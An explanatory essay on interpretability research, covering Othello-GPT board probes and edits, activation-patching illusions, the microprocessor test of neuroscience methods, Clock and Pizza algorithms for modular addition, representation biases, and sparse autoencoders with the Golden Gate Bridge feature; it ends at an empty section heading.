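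A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, am + bt + k. To label both kinds of black disc correctly, it needs a + b + k and −a − b + k to be positive, and adding the two shows that k must be positive. By the same reasoning, the two kinds of white disc require k to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both requirements, even if the model represents m and t perfectly. A nonlinear probe can compute the product of m and t, so the probes of Li and colleagues were probably doing this calculation themselves.

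The relative labels suit the task because the model has to predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both once it refers to "mine" and "yours". Some of the model's attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

The new directions also made editing simpler. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. These edits averaged 0.10 errors, about as good as the older method's 0.12. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

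So the first linear probes had failed because the researchers probed for the wrong concept, and a better classifier would have hidden the mistake. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They add that the natural concept may not always be clear. If a neuron held the square of the distance between two objects, someone could call it a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of the squared distance used in Newton's law of gravity.

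Later work supports the claim that the model tracks the board. Many discs never change colour, so a probe might score well just by detecting who played on each square. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with baselines that ignore all colour changes. The fullest baseline uses who last played on the square and how long ago. The comparison supported the claim most strongly with the relative labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that they too had learned the layout of the board.

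### How the model computes the board

By 2023, researchers knew that the model tracked the board state and that its predictions depended on that state. They did not know how it computed the board state from the moves played, or how it used the board state to predict legal moves.

Empty squares were easy to identify. A square is empty if nobody has played on it, and the first layer's attention heads copy the list of played squares to later positions. A linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy immediately after that step.

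Ownership is harder, because the discs that change colour on one move depend on what changed on earlier moves. A person would update the board move by move, up to 60 times, but the model has only eight layers. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, pointed out that the model also can't start from its own finished board for the previous move. By the layer where that board is complete, the current one is complete too.

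In that report, researchers found evidence that the model combines many small rules, each covering a few squares. One rule in the first two layers effectively shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. When B4 or C4 is "mine", the rule is wrong and the model takes longer to settle on the right board. Other rules correct the error in later layers.

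The network seems to compute legal moves in much the same way. An Othello board has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 (counting from zero) lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percent on average, while other squares hardly changed. In the final layer, ablation raised the probability by 15 percent, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely, perhaps to even out the probabilities.

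*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search. The researchers fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, using the true state of the board to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then chose a pattern that makes a square legal, ablated the neurons whose trees matched it, and checked the model's probability for that square. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 percent of cases. When a different pattern made the square legal, the same ablation did this in only 7.9 percent of cases. The neurons do some of what their trees describe, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them, which implies other mechanisms that the trees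 miss.

Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and don't fit local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tries rules of one general form, a run of n "mine" discs in a given direction ending at a "yours" disc. If rules of that form covered the whole board, the collection would have a short description. Another commenter on the 2024 report made the same point, saying that a simple program for checking legal moves, run in parallel, would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks. The researchers themselves said they could not rule out a single compact algorithm.

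### Predicting well without the expected model

A model may track the board for the task it was trained on without relying on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by retraining Othello models on small sets of examples in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. They repeated this with many sets of labels and compared the models' guesses on new games, using two scores:

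respecting the board = how often two games that reach the same board get the same guess

distinguishing boards = 1 − how often two games that reach different boards get the same guess

The transformer first trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 and 0.624, while a transformer without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. For the four other network designs, learning Othello first raised the score for respecting the board, in one case from 0.228 to 0.632, but lowered the score for distinguishing boards in all four.

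The models tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained one model to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet its board frequently had exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models recover only "enough of" the board to predict what comes next.

A transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Researchers then trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

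The editing experiments tested how a finished model predicts moves, so these results don't contradict them. An activation that contains the board also contains other information, such as the order of the moves, and retraining can draw on any of it. But the results count against the larger claim that a readable, editable board amounts to a general understanding of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates a weak sense of "world model", which requires only that the state of the world be decodable, from a strong sense, which also requires the world model to be coherent, causally used and able to support new tasks. It also reports that in a 2024 test of coherence, a model trained on random Othello games passed and one trained on championship games failed. The probes had shown a similar gap, with error rates of 1.7 percent for the first model and 9.4 percent for the second.

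How well edits work on a board that a probe can decode may depend on the rules of the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained identical transformers on standard Othello and three simpler versions. The board was easy to decode in all of them, but edits worked less well each time the researchers simplified the rules. In one version, discs never change colour, and every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order. Each square's colour is then fixed in advance, so a probe can decode the board from activations that encode only which squares are occupied. Edits also worked much less well in a version where legal moves still depend on the whole board, so the explanation cannot always be that the model can predict legal moves without it.

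Brodjian and colleagues found an opposite kind of failure in an artificial world of two moving discs, where editing activations along probe directions did not move the discs in the model's predictions. The discs did move when the researchers trained a second network to convert disc positions into an activation, then replaced the model's activation with that network's output. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the probe found the wrong directions.

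### Whether a successful edit can mislead

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

h̃ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Patching along a direction v changes the output only if the two runs differ along v and something downstream responds to v. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. The disconnected direction differs between the runs, but no later computation depends on it. The dormant direction can affect the output, but it has the same value in both runs. Patching along their sum copies the difference in the disconnected direction into the dormant one, which can then change the output.

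Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output, because h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose the input is 1, and the researcher replaces the activation's component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the component from a run on 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5, even though h₃ has not changed.

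They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences it must complete with a name. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The correct answer is "Mary", and the model relies partly on which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to find directions whose patching would push the model towards "John". They searched in the residual stream and inside an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The figures show the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary". Above 100, the model on average prefers "John".

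| What the researchers patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". The MLP has at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions, which have no effect on its output, because it compresses 3,072 internal numbers into 768. The researchers found a stronger direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where earlier components cannot bypass the patch at that position.

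Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that in the copying network, even the good direction h₃ fails the test of removing the disconnected part. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so part of h₃ is disconnected too. By their calculation, patching along what remains gives 1.8, while the full patch gives 5.

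That figure comes from leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives 5, and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because in such a small network the connected parts of both directions point the same way. So the test can't separate good directions from bad in this example, but the reason differs from the one Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues had noted that rotating the three numbers makes the misleading direction look like the real one. Their argument relies on GPT-2, where the MLP is a distinct component and patching all of it doesn't have the effect that patching one direction does.

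Wu and colleagues also object to how Makelov and colleagues measured success. The patch that scored 46.7 percent on this measure made the model answer "John" in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the odds this far is still important. The model usually favours "Mary" by about 33 to 1, and the patch would cut that to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large effect even if the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues do seem right to criticise a second experiment, on recalling facts, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where both found a direction that reliably switched the answer.

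The Othello edits are much less exposed to this problem because the researchers edited the residual stream and chose directions for how well they predicted the board state, not for their effect on moves. A dormant direction doesn't vary with the board, so including it doesn't make a probe more accurate.

However, a successful edit does not show how much the model relies on the board in an ordinary game. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which all 64 squares could be read, and the earliest at which the legal moves could. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the board, even when the researchers counted only the squares that make those moves legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the model may be able to find them with a simpler shortcut. Yet editing the board at this stage still changed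 the predictions to match, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves. If so, the later layers can respond to an edited board even when the model has already found the right moves without using the board.

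## Systems whose workings are known: modular addition, a microprocessor and trained test networks

Researchers know the rules of Othello but do not fully understand how Othello-GPT applies them, so they cannot check whether each other's conclusions about the network are correct. They can instead test their methods on a system that somebody already understands.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

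Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran standard neuroscience analyses on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulator accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They could record 3,510 transistors at once and disable any of them, far more access than anyone has to a human brain.

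Engineers already know how a microprocessor works, and a successful method of analysis would lead towards their description. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending the contents of two registers (small internal stores) to an adder. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Several methods found real structure. Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six closely tracked the chip's clock, and one tracked the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. These findings are correct, and much like those of a successful probe, but they don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

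Other results were misleading. Neuroscientists often look for neurons whose firing rate follows some property of what an animal sees, so Jonas and Kording looked for transistors whose switching rate followed the brightness of the latest pixel. A few followed it strongly, but they knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed had no direct connection with pixel brightness. They suspected the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. They also tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

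They then tested lesions, the equivalent of ablation, by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped only one for 186. The transistors in this last group belong to simple general-purpose circuits such as adders, and a different game might well need the same ones. Someone who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

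The lesions are a reason for caution about ablation as well as about reading. Disabling a certain transistor stops Donkey Kong from starting, but this intervention shows only that the game depends on the transistor. "Needed for Donkey Kong" is a very poor description of what the transistor does. The Othello edits were more informative because the researchers could predict exactly how the legal moves should change.

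Jonas and Kording call their use of these methods naive, and the test was harsh in some ways. They ran only three games and simulated only the start of each. They think they would have learned more from the lesions if they had controlled exactly which code the chip ran. Better theories would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

### Addition on a circle

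Researchers who study modular addition have both of these advantages, because the network performs a single operation whose mathematics is well known. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 percent, but it did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and the researchers analysed the network's internal workings to explain it.

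The researchers noticed the pattern in the activations before they knew the algorithm. The paper credits Tom Lieberum with finding "surprising periodicity" early in the project, and Neel Nanda with working out the algorithm from the weights. Earlier still, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) had plotted the vectors that small networks learned for each number in an addition task. In one plot, the network's answer could be read from the midpoint between the vectors for two numbers. In this case, reading the representations came first and led to an explanation. But the researchers started with a regularity that nobody had labelled and then asked what it was for, whereas others studying grammar had picked a concept and trained a probe to find it.

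The instrument was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the network's embeddings, the vectors it stores for the numbers 0 to 112. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a strength much above zero. A strong frequency k means that the embeddings place each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113

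With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, while with k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sixth is easy to read from the embeddings but apparently contributes little to the answer.

Adding numbers modulo 113 is the same as adding their angles on such a circle. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

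cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. A single frequency does not separate the candidates well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer lands almost opposite the right one on the circle and scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores high at all five frequencies, so it gets the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

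### Removing frequencies

To test this account, the researchers removed parts of the computation and recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error. The MLP's activation has 512 numbers, but if the account is right, only ten directions in it should matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

| What the researchers changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| Kept only the ten directions in the MLP | 0.00000012 |
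| Removed the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |
| Kept only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |

Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 4.73, and the network did worse than that without the ten directions. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

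In the modular addition network, ten directions out of 512 are both necessary and sufficient for the task. This is much stronger evidence than amnesic probing gave for dependency labels in BERT, where deleting random directions did nearly as much damage as deleting the ones that predicted the labels. Replacing 433 of the modular addition network's 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3 percent.

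Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on its training data without them. The circular algorithm began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the ordinary loss on new pairs began its sudden drop only after about 9,400. The improvement looks abrupt only because the memorised answers persist until late in training. But the researchers had to know which frequencies the finished network would use, so the method could not have predicted when grokking would happen.

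### One circle, two algorithms

A circle in the embeddings does not by itself show how the network adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In another, they fixed the attention at a constant value, so that it could only add the two embeddings. Both learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy. The researchers argued that the first uses the algorithm described above, which they call Clock, and that the second uses a different one, which they call Pizza.

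The difference is easiest to see on a clock face, where w = 2π/12, or 30° per hour, and 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. The 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.866, −0.5), and the 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866).

Clock multiplies the coordinates to add the angles:

cos(450°) = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin(450°) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

The point (0, 1) lies at 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

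Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint, (−0.683, −0.683), lies inside the circle at an angle of 225°, halfway between 210° and 240°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is again 90°, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45°, and doubling that gives 90° too. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The region around this line forms two opposite slices, which give Pizza its name.

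Pizza can double an angle without multiplying, because for any angle t,

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation is rough in places. At 22.5°, it gives 0.54 when the true value is 0.71. For a midpoint (x, y), the doubled point has these coordinates:

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 7 + 8, the new point's coordinates are 0 and 0.966, so it lies at exactly 90°. A transformer's MLP can compute absolute values easily. Multiplying two inputs is harder, and Clock uses attention to do it. The Pizza network that the researchers examined used a more complicated version of the calculation with absolute values.

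The two methods agree on the answer here, but Pizza's result has a length of 0.966 instead of 1. In general, its length is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The length scales all of Pizza's scores, and a short result leaves little to choose between the right answer and its rivals.

| Sum, modulo 12 | Distance round the dial | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
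|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 11 + 4 = 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the numbers are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although those numbers add up to 10, so Pizza cannot distinguish the two sums using this circle alone. Networks solve this by using several circles with different frequencies.

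Checking whether the score for the right answer changes with a − b therefore distinguishes the algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score varies among pairs with the same a − b, compared with its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the score, and a value near 1 means that it hardly matters. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

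"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares how small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the output. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the effects should be identical. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The similarity was 99 percent for the network with constant attention and 33 percent for the other network.

When all but one circle in the constant-attention network were removed, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75 percent. This is a reason to be wary of accepting a partial fit as an explanation, because without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 percent might have looked like decent support for the wrong algorithm.

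The constant-attention network had three additional circles in its embeddings, suited to the pairs that its main circles handle badly. These were clearly visible, but on their own they gave only 16.7 percent accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training to make up for the main circles' weaknesses and then lost most of their importance. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers the researchers trained had circular embeddings by their measure. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the analysis of those networks for later.

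### The dispute over Clock

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) challenges the division into two algorithms. It examines the inputs to the MLP's neurons, grouped by frequency, in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the pairs of input numbers filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variation. If attention had already added the angles, as Clock requires, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on a single point of a circle.

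They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. They found that the transformers with ordinary and constant attention gave very similar results, and that neither of the two measures proposed by Zhong and colleagues could always distinguish them. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

However, the networks are not identical. On the measure that compares small changes to the two inputs, the paper's statistics show a "very strong difference" between ordinary and constant attention. An appendix adds that with ordinary attention, some neurons receive a signal that depends directly on a + b, because attention acts as a weak form of multiplication. The evidence seems to fit a difference of degree, in which ordinary attention does a little of what Clock describes and the MLP does most of the computation.

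Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues build on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which describes all these networks as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors, much as the networks combine several circles, each ambiguous on its own. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) revisits how a trained network uses its Fourier features to add and proposes an answer for two-layer networks without attention.

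Nobody in this dispute has withdrawn the claim that these networks have circular embeddings, but the account of what the networks do with the circles has changed. Removing frequencies could not have shown whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, because both end with waves in a + b at the same frequencies, and deleting those would ruin either one. The researchers needed a second hypothesis and a measurement for which the two hypotheses predict different results.

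### Features that matter equally but look unequal

Modular addition is a single task. When a network does several things at once, some of what it computes may be much easier to see than the rest. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute functions they had chosen.

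In the basic experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two things about them through separate outputs:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Only five of the network's 32 inputs matter. The easy output copies one of them, and the hard output indicates whether an odd number of the other four are on. The network learned to compute both perfectly, including for inputs absent from its training. In the last layer before the outputs, each feature has the same role of determining one output through a weighted sum.

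The researchers measured how much of the variation in that layer's activations each feature accounted for. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50 percent for the easy feature and about 5 percent for the hard one.

For both features, adding or subtracting the average difference between activations with and without the feature could flip the network's answer about it on every test input, without changing the answer about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations. The amount of variation a feature accounts for is therefore a bad measure of how much the output depends on it.

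Many common analyses treat variation as a sign of importance, and the imbalance distorts them:

- Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which activations vary most. With only the top two directions kept, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until the researchers kept at least four. A plot of the top two shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any sign of the hard one.
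- Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. A network that computes both features looked very similar to one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks.
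- Recordings from single neurons are affected too. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to have the same weakness, because they are trained to reproduce activations accurately, and the features that vary most contribute most to that accuracy.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variation keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest arises because a network can compute a complicated function in several ways. For example, it can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both" or "the first alone or the second alone", and the two methods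 produce different activations. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the imbalance disappeared.

The direction of the bias is less predictable than the simple example suggests, so a researcher cannot correct for it by assuming that it always favours simple features. Features that were rare in the training data accounted for less of the variation than common ones, and transformers represented features more strongly if they had to output them earlier. But some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. With one common training method and a moderate amount of dropout, the hard feature was represented slightly more strongly than the easy one.

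### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, an extreme case in which the contents of a computation are unreadable by design. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted value, which someone with the key could decrypt to get the result of the corresponding step in the ordinary calculation.

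Addition modulo 12 gives a simple example of computing on hidden numbers. Suppose someone hides 7 by adding a secret 5, which gives 0, and hides 8 by adding a secret 9, which gives 5. A machine adds 0 and 5 and returns 5. The owner subtracts both secrets, 5 − 14 = −9, and gets 3, which is 7 + 8 modulo 12. If the owner picks new secrets at random each time, an observer can learn nothing about the inputs from the numbers inside the machine. Real schemes also support multiplication, so they can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

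The example shows that a system can compute something without representing it in a form that a probe could read, but it is not evidence that trained networks work this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and the paper suggests that such practical constraints may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats.

### What the researchers would still use readings for

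Lampinen and colleagues do not recommend giving up on the analysis of representations. The easy feature that stands out in their networks does control an output, and two networks that look similar because they share it do share part of their computation. Strongly represented features also affect later learning. In the 2024 study, new classifiers trained on a network's activations relied more on the easy feature when both features predicted the labels equally well and the predictions were reliable.

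They doubt that such analysis can give a complete understanding. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter to behaviour. Their own check for alternative ways of representing the hard feature worked only because they already knew which four inputs it used.

Interventions help, but researchers usually choose their targets with the same biased tools, so they may confirm the role of every feature they found and still miss others. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also overwhelm the contribution of a second and make the first look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore want researchers to describe a system's behaviour as fully as possible and check which parts of it the known features explain. An unexplained output would be obvious in a network with only two, but they concede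 that a full description may be hard to get for a brain or any other system with a much wider range of behaviour.

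## Sparse autoencoders: a dictionary of features whose roles are unknown

Lampinen and colleagues knew every feature in their networks because they had chosen the features. Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, and researchers have worked hard since 2023 to make one. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. The plan is to list the features first and find out later what the model does with them.

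### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Many neurons in a model's MLPs seemed to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which made them poor entries for a dictionary of features, though they were the natural choice. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

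The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs three features. It can place their directions 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0). A later layer can test for each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. Here the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the layer finds the right feature. If the first two features occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and each scores only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely coincide. But the first neuron changes with all three features, so someone who watched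 only that neuron could make little sense of it.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers found that small networks trained on artificial data learn to represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare. In a space with thousands of dimensions, far more directions than that can be nearly perpendicular to each other, so features stored along them hardly interfere. If language models work this way, the dictionary has to contain many more features than the model has neurons.

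### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which gives each dictionary entry a strength, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation h from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in this activation. The number of features, n, may run to millions. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise a loss with two terms:

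loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second keeps the description sparse by penalising every active feature, and λ sets how strong this second penalty is.

The three directions above show why the penalty is necessary. With b at zero, the strengths (1, 0, 0) rebuild the activation (1, 0) exactly, but so do (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature. The penalty also distorts the result a little, because a strength of 0.95 gives a total loss of 0.0975, slightly less than the 0.1 for the exact answer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. They trained a dictionary of 16 million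 features on activations from GPT-4, and had to deal with entries that never become active, another common problem.

Neither term in the loss measures what the rest of the model does with the activation, so a small reconstruction error may have a large effect on later layers. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* pointed out that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was hard to see in published figures because the same rise in prediction error is much more serious in a good model than in a poor one. Neel Nanda replied that converting the error into computing power accurately is hard.

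### How a feature gets its name

A trained SAE identifies its features only by number. To name them, researchers run the original model on a large collection of text, find the passages where a feature is most active, and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They can score the description by asking another model to use it to predict where the feature will be active.

These labels can misdescribe the inputs that activate a feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It was not active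 on the French phrase at all.

Even an accurate name of this kind describes only what activates the feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. Judged by those texts, the neuron seems to mix computer security and scripture, but it has the same simple effect in both cases. Researchers name SAE features in the same way, so those names can also omit what a feature does.

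### The Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers did test the effect of the best-known feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65 percent never became active. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

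One feature was active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version of the model for a day.

The experiment showed that the direction can influence the model's output in a way that matches the feature's name. As with steering in general, it is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because in normal use the feature reaches at most a tenth of the strength used in the experiment. The researchers also had to hand-pick a few interesting features to test out of millions.

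### Names for a network that has learned nothing

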